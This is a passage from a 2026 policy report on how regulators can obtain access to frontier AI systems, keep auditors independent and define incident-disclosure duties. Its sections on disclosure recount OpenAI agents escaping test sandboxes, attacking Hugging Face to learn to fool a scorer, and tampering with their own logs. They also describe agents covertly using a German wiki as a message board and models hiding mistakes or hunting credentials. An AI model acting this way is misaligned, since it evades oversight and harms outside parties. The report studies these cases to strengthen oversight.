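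The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a better arrangement than AISI, which has no legal power to demand information or reports from companies. In 2025 the FCA launched AI Live Testing, in which financial firms apply to try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. Taking part is voluntary, but under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 the FCA can also demand information from any firm it authorises and require an expert report on the firm, usually at the firm's expense. A bank that declines to join AI Live Testing therefore still can't keep its AI system from the regulator.

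The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a useful middle option. Under section 100, the communications regulator Ofcom can make an online service let it watch remotely, in real time, how the service's features and algorithms work, including during a test of a kind that Ofcom specifies. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice, and failure to comply is a criminal offence. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, but the same technique would suit AI developers that worry about theft, because the company operates its own system and the inspector never gets a login. However, the company can prepare during the notice period, so the regulator still needs to check that it is watching the system people use.

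### Limits in American constitutional law

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A judge can issue that warrant without evidence of a violation if the inspection follows a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit. A law that authorizes random inspections of AI developers should therefore set out how the regulator picks the companies and dates.

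The government can sometimes inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an automobile junkyard, it must have a substantial interest and show that warrantless inspections are necessary, and the law must limit their time, place and scope. Relying on this exception for an AI law would be risky, because AI has little history of regulation and the Supreme Court noted in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years.

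*Patel* is also the best guide to what a drafter should do instead. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck this down because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker first. It added that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing. An AI law should similarly let a developer challenge a demand before it faces a penalty, but forbid it to delete or alter anything in the meantime. This ban matters more for AI than for hotels because a developer may delete its logs automatically after 30 days.

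The legal standard is lower for written demands than for physical entry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Regulators can get most of what they need from an AI developer with written demands.

Trade secrets raise a separate question, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given the EPA, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. The government could owe compensation if it broke a promise of confidentiality that was in the law when Monsanto submitted the data, but not if Monsanto had submitted the data in return for permission to sell, knowing that the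 law allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore set its confidentiality terms before the regulator collects anything. A regulator that examines weights on the company's own servers and keeps its findings secret runs a much lower risk of owing compensation than one that publishes them.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this kind of protection to physical access. The Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it treated health and safety inspections differently. The government can generally require such inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration if they are proportionate and related to its purpose. This is a good reason to tie access to registration. Internal systems are harder to cover this way, because a company that needs no permission to run its own model receives nothing in return for letting inspectors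 in. A law could fix that by requiring registration before a company trains or runs a model above a certain size.

### Limits in EU law

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, although their employees do. EU law gives companies a limited one. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove a violation. But it can't make the company admit the violation. The AI Office can therefore ask which agents had internet access on a certain day and when staff first saw an alert. It shouldn't ask whether the company failed to manage a systemic risk.

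Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court held that a person can refuse to give answers that might expose them to a criminal or punitive penalty. That right could be an obstacle to staff interviews. A law can reduce the obstacle by barring the regulator from using an employee's answers to punish that employee.

EU measures must also be proportionate, meaning suited to their purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. For AI, this is a legal reason to increase access step by step. The regulator should explain each step in writing, and the explanation has to be specific. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a Commission demand for a large amount of company data because its stated reasons were too vague. A demand that names a breach, a period and the agents involved should be much safer than one for "all information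 about safety incidents", which could easily be annulled for the same reason.

Courts can also change how access works without blocking it. In 2020 Facebook challenged a Commission demand for documents matching a long list of search terms, arguing that many would be private and irrelevant. The president of the EU's General Court ordered that sensitive personal documents go into a virtual data room, where a few Commission staff could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present. Inspectors could read flagged chatbot conversations in much the same way.

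### Which systems the power reaches

A power to demand access is of little use if the law doesn't cover the system the regulator needs to inspect. The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, but it is unclear how far they cover models that a company uses only internally.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would bring internal use within its scope, along with possible objections. Kwon and Casper draw on that work and think the Act covers most internal systems. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use". Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but one of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose) treats a model as placed on the market once it is part of a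 system in service. Companies nearly always connect an internal model to tools and data before relying on it, so this reading would cover most internal models. The argument is plausible but somewhat fragile, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties by themselves.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering only what happens before any use, internal or external. A separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that a model that speeds up commercial development doesn't qualify.

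These readings will matter for the summer's incidents, in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately, outside a laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though the agents reached real companies. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the market.

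American laws have different gaps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a review before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. It would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the law for years with little chance of detection.

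A law could define which internal systems it covers in two ways. It could use criteria based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can access sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. These criteria are close to the actual risk, but the regulator has to trust the company's description. The law could instead cover systems above a threshold for the total computing power used to run the model. This is easier to verify, but it could include a harmless system that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

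A law could require companies to register any system that passes a computing threshold, and the regulator would then decide how closely to inspect it based on its functions. The law could also exempt research from the rules for products without exempting it from inspection. If research were exempt from inspection, the regulator could examine a chatbot after its release but not the agent that broke into another company's servers during a test. Researchers would worry about the burden, with some reason, so research inspections should apply only to the few companies above the frontier threshold and not to universities.

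### Clauses a workable power needs

| Clause | What it should provide |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Registration of frontier developers and of their internal systems above a computing threshold |
| Research and testing | No exemption from access for frontier developers, even if product rules don't apply |
| Object of access | The whole live system, including safeguards, tools, permissions, monitoring and logs |
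| Contents of a demand | Legal basis, specific reasons, system and version, form of access, deadline, and whether the demand is binding |
| Level of access | Up to what the company's own employees have, with written reasons for each more intrusive step |
| Continuous data | An explicit duty to supply a feed, with its contents and duration |
| Remote viewing | A right to watch the company run a test that the regulator chooses |
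| Preservation | A ban on deleting or altering relevant records from the moment the demand arrives |
| Legal challenge | A hearing within days, before any penalty for refusal |
| Inspections on site | A warrant based on a neutral plan or a specific suspicion, with an exception for emergencies |
| Urgent orders | Power to pause internal use as well as a release, with quick review by a judge |
| Secrecy | Terms fixed before collection, and a reason for each claim that a document is confidential |
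| Interviews | Factual questions, and no use of employees' answers to punish them |
| Obstruction | A separate violation that covers edited logs, unreadable files and connections too slow to use |
| Time limit | A clock that starts when the regulator discovers a hidden fact, with a final cut-off |

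## Choosing inspectors and keeping them independent

The European Commission gained the power to demand access to AI models in August 2026, when the unit responsible for using that power had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Within weeks, the AI Office had sent questions to more than 30 companies, which left roughly one person for each. At the Federal Reserve's staffing ratio for large banks, 36 people could monitor about two developers.

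A regulator in that position needs help. It can appoint outside experts for particular jobs, or the law can require developers to hire auditors.

### Government staff, appointed experts and hired auditors

Government inspectors can use whatever powers the law provides, and they get to know a company over several years, but qualified people are hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a government can attract such people. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, has 15 to 20. Supervising five developers continuously at the Federal Reserve's ratio would take a large share of the people already doing this work.

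Government staff don't depend on the company for their pay, but they depend on politicians. Tarullo cites an October 2025 plan to cut the Federal Reserve's bank supervision staff by 30%. Fees on developers would protect an AI regulator's budget only if the legislature couldn't divert them.

Appointed experts can use the regulator's powers without being its employees. The EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could bring in a virologist for two weeks instead of employing one all year. The main worry is conflicts of interest. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be inspecting, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding all of them could leave too few people. The paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs, a rule that would also suit appointed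 experts.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

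The developer makes the redactions to the auditor's report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. If an auditor describes a serious failure, the state might receive the report with that passage blacked out as a trade secret. Illinois could fix this by adding a sentence to the law.

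| | Government staff | Appointed experts | Hired auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Deep knowledge of one company, but hard to recruit | Specialists for a particular question | Specialists who may have seen several developers |
| Cost | Permanent salaries, which fees can cover | A fee for each job | From about $300,000 to several million dollars, paid by the developer |
| Independence | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Good if they disclose shares and other clients | Weak, because they want the company to hire them again |
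| What they may demand | Whatever the law allows | The same, within their assignment | What the contract or the audit law provides |

### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
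|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, any record or employee | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
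| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the two higher levels as not yet feasible. This is a serious limitation for a regulator worried about concealment, because auditors at the two lower levels largely assume that the company isn't deceiving them. These auditors can find careless testing or a safety policy that staff ignore. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, so they had little reason to exaggerate the limits.

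Real engagements don't always fit one level. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. They could read the company's code, internal documents, and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the monitoring and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI.

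The assessors had close to AAL-2 access, but they had three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, and examined only one system. They assessed it as it stood on 21 July, although OpenAI was already changing it. A contract or an access order should therefore specify the time and scope as carefully as the level of access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost up to about 40,000 to do properly,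 so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new rules. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

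1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

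The researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

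The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

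The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, going from 57% under the old system to about 60% under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made almost all of the cuts in pollution. Better auditors may therefore do little if the company expects no serious penalty for what they find.

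The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state, with software that assigns the auditors at random.

### What carries over to AI

Illinois's rules on competence and payment resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. A developer can't pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor next year. The simplest remedy is to let the state choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its agency's administrative costs, and it could collect the audit money the same way. Auditing five developers at AAL-2 would cost at least $5 million a year.

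Random assignment is less useful when there are few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer, and some of them would have conflicts of interest. The regulator can pick the auditor itself rather than leave the choice to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would in AI.

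Rechecking works very well for the auditor's tests, because a second team can rerun a fifth of them on the same saved version of the model. That is a fairer comparison than measuring a factory's wastewater again ten days later. But the team can't rerun a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy has the same limitation and could tempt them to concentrate on what the second team can check.

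The experiment tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that several parts would probably fail alone. Higher fees without rechecks, for example, would make careless auditing more profitable, so a state that adopts only the cheapest part shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

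### Why bounties can fail

A government might instead pay auditors for every violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a "regulatory market", where the government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators. The United States may adopt something similar. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that large developers hire as auditors, and Virginia is studying a similar scheme.

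In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The AI companies see this and then decide whether to take safety precautions. If a regulator invests, companies may take precautions because they expect it to catch violations. The regulator then finds no violations and earns no bounties to cover what it spent. A regulator that doesn't invest avoids the expense, so soon no regulator invests and the companies go back to skipping precautions.

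Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Whether this rewards careful audits depends on the government's own checks. As a simplified example, suppose a careful audit costs *c* more than a careless one, the fee is *g*, and the government discovers a missed violation with probability *d*. Ignoring the costs common to both, a careful regulator keeps *g* − *c*, while a careless one whose client is behaving unsafely can expect (1 − *d*)*g*. Being careful therefore pays better only if *dg* > *c*.

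If careful work costs an auditor an extra $400,000 and the government rechecks 20% of audits, the fee has to exceed $2 million for careful work to be more profitable, even if every recheck finds what the auditor missed. Rechecking half of the audits lowers that minimum to $800,000. The threat of losing future assignments would lower it further.

This is theory, and it assumes that companies can tell a careful regulator from a careless one. That seems realistic for AI developers, which work closely with their evaluators. Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat followed much the same principle, with some success. In both cases somebody outside the market has to check the auditors' work, so a government that relies on private auditors still needs skilled staff of its own.

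### Capture through jobs and habit

Inspectors can come to serve the industry they inspect, which regulators call capture. One cause is that an inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to antagonize it, and frontier developers can pay far more than a government. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that private evaluators also need good relations with the developer to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to soften their conclusions even if nobody offers them money.

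In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tracked the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks were hiring people who understood demanding rules more than they were rewarding leniency, though it can't rule out favours in individual cases.

Bias that comes from habit is harder to detect. Inspectors who spend every day with a company's engineers can start to share the engineers' view of which risks are normal, without being dishonest. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its bank supervision. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

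### Testing the remedies

Rotation moves inspectors to another company before they become too comfortable. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, because the plant also chose the next auditor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally moved its resident inspectors after at most seven years. Beim's evidence suggests this may be too slow, but an AI inspector who leaves after six months will have barely learned how the company's systems work. A reasonable compromise is to replace a quarter of each team every year, so that nobody stays longer than four years and every team keeps some experienced people.

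Rotating the inspectors on site doesn't help if the problem is at headquarters. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant, but its Inspector General later found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner the expense. Decisions about whether to act on findings need protection too, for example through a rule that senior officials must give written reasons when they overrule their inspectors.

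A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between inspecting a company and working for it. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they were responsible for. Longer bans are risky in AI because there are so few experts, and some would refuse a government job that kept them out of the industry for long afterwards. For people who have recently left a developer, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting them work on narrow technical questions in an audit of that developer, but not lead it. A regulator could do the same, and keep former employees away from decisions about their old company.

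There is better evidence for using a second team. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. More banks failed in states where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. A second team should therefore have a different employer if possible. The AI Office could ask AISI or another national institute to repeat part of an evaluation, if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it.

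But independence doesn't guarantee good supervision. Tarullo notes that failings in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that collapsed in 2023 lasted for several years, under agency leaders appointed by both parties. He expects such failures to recur even when agency leaders want strong supervision. Senior officials find it hard to judge the work of the supervisors under them because so much of a bank's risk is hidden from outsiders. They respond by standardising the work, which can discourage supervisors from using the judgement they were hired for. AI developers are at least as opaque, so a second team reviewing an inspection should start with the evidence and reach its own conclusion, rather than checking whether the first team completed every form.

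Tarullo thinks AI may be the best way to improve bank supervision, although he would also make smaller reforms in the meantime. AI tools could help a small team read a developer's logs, but the regulator would need to test those tools as carefully as it tests its human inspectors.

Publishing findings lets outsiders judge the inspectors as well as the company. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the public learned this only afterwards. Secrecy is easier to justify in banking than in AI, because bad news can cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have survived. AI developers have no depositors, but publishing details of an unfixed security weakness would help attackers. An AI regulator could publish the number of unresolved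 findings at each developer and how long each has been overdue, and withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the problem.

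## Defining what developers must disclose

A regulator can punish a developer for staying silent only if a rule required it to speak. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue under the main securities anti-fraud rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits, but not over silence alone. An AI law should therefore list what developers must disclose and also forbid half-truths.

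### How OpenAI disclosed two incidents

OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach soon after discovering it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, named its models publicly on 21 July and published a 37-page report on 26 August.

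Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an attack wouldn't have helped, but a duty to report earlier escapes might have, if OpenAI had recognised them.

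In the second case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done but did not disclose it. The agents had spent about two months using DSEwiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows their activity stopping on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

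The researchers published their report on Friday 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the company's confirmation to the next day. If employees did shut the agents down on 22 June, somebody at OpenAI had known for about 75 days by publication. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

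OpenAI said it had treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, and had already disclosed similar examples. It handled the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary security incident because that breach had harmed another company. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and an X post quoted by Gizmodo shows it writing that it was "past time for us to define standards". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed a standard, the EU's code of practice, but accepts that the wiki case doesn't clearly fit any of its categories.

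OpenAI may have reported an incident to a regulator without telling the public. On 7 September a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission had received an incident report and was looking into it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when the report had arrived. If it came in July, OpenAI had informed the authority and kept the matter from the public, but if it came in September, the authority may have learned of the case from the press. Regulators could settle such questions by publishing the date of each report, even when they keep its contents secret.

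Two members of Congress had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Their letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could refuse without penalty.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with reports on six more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), these included models concealing mistakes, searching for credentials without permission and uploading files to public websites.

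Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally need a larger investigation, which takes longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

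This is better than having no deadlines, and few companies would volunteer six embarrassing incidents. But the cases with outside victims are the most likely to miss the fixed deadlines. The appeal also does little to prevent a repeat of the wiki case, since Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had kept that case quiet.

The dates are unclear too. OpenAI described the six incidents as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed some of the incidents long afterwards. A mandatory report should therefore include both when the event happened and when the company learned of it.

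### Testing the breach against state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach soon after it became public.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. They cover death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach fits none of these three categories.

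The remaining category covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research has made the deception criterion easier to meet. Forlini reports that the investigation found the agents worked hard to tamper with logs of their own actions, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, but the agents also escaped their sandbox.

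Lawyers and journalists disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than to elicit deception. Their reading fits the law's wording better. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape during a test.

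Catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and Arnold and Llerena see only a distant connection to a future disaster. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week. A court could reasonably decide either way, so a company reluctant to report has a respectable argument for staying silent.

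Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition requires a developer to decide, before it reports an event, whether the model intended to deceive and whether the event increased the risk of a catastrophe. An investigation should answer those questions. They recommend that laws cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Developers would still have to report deception, but they would also have to report these events when no deception was involved.

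The wiki case is even further from the state definition because it involved no break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. Under California's law, the developer would have reported to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

### European rules and federal bills

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found its evidence on 20 July, so its first report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due by 25 July if the rules applied to the test.

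Two bills in Congress are broader. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill is a separate version of part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. It uses the same four categories as the states, but stolen weights and loss of control would count even if no one is killed or injured. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

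The bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that escapes its sandbox is arguably out of its developer's control, but the developer could argue that it was always able to switch the agent off. The sponsors could prevent this dispute by stating that an agent's unauthorised access to an outside network counts as loss of control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would leave developers less room to dispute what they must report. They would have seven days to report behaviour that shows a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get around safeguards. Behaviour during an evaluation would be exempt only if the test alone elicited it, the model isn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in use. The bill also covers near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious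 harm. It would apply only to models and developers that the Commerce Department designates.

| Rule | Deadline for an ordinary report | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? | Would it cover the wiki case? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Doubtful | Very unlikely | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Doubtful | Very unlikely | Takes effect in January 2027 |
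| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably, unless the Act's research exemption applies | Doubtful | In force for companies that signed it |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Probably, as loss of control | Arguable | Not passed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Yes, for a designated model | Yes, for a designated model | Not passed |

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The FRONTIER Act would override the state reporting duties, which makes its vague terms riskier. If courts read "loss of control" narrowly, states couldn't require broader reporting.

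### Would wide triggers flood the regulator?

The main objection to wide triggers is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and each attempt might count as deceiving an evaluator. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and one in 10,000 includes an attempt to get around a restriction. That one company would produce about 36,500 reportable events a year, or about 1,000 for each of the AI Office's 36 staff to read.

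Banks have over-reported suspicious transactions for years, and American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how high fines for missed reports can make the problem worse. A bank that fears being fined will report every transaction that looks slightly odd, and the authorities can no longer tell which ones it considers suspicious. A developer facing a large penalty for concealment would have the same reason to report everything.

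Arnold and Llerena reply that a broad reporting duty can impose little burden. The developer would first send a simple notice, then a thorough report once it has dealt with the event or when officials ask for one. They would also let companies combine minor events into anonymous totals. The EU code also stages its reports, with updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires supplementary reports as new facts emerge.

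For the 36,500 attempts, the developer could send a monthly count, sorted by type, of those its safeguards stopped. It would send a separate notice within 72 hours only if an agent got past a safeguard, reached an outside system or successfully hid its actions. The regulator could request full reports on a random sample of the minor events to check that the developer isn't classifying serious ones as minor. The law should also treat related events as one incident, so that a case like Hugging Face, where investigators identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, doesn't require 1,200 notices.

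A notice needs only the date, the exact system, whether the danger continues and whether outsiders have been harmed. Current laws are weakest on the fuller report, for which they require little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would want to know about the breach, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its report, but Forlini notes that it left out the specific prompt researchers gave the agents.

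Short notices will contain mistakes. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report, and the law should not treat an honest early error as a lie. But the deadline for the full report has to be as binding as the one for the notice. Otherwise a company can submit a short, vague notice on time and never send the full report.

### Which test results to disclose

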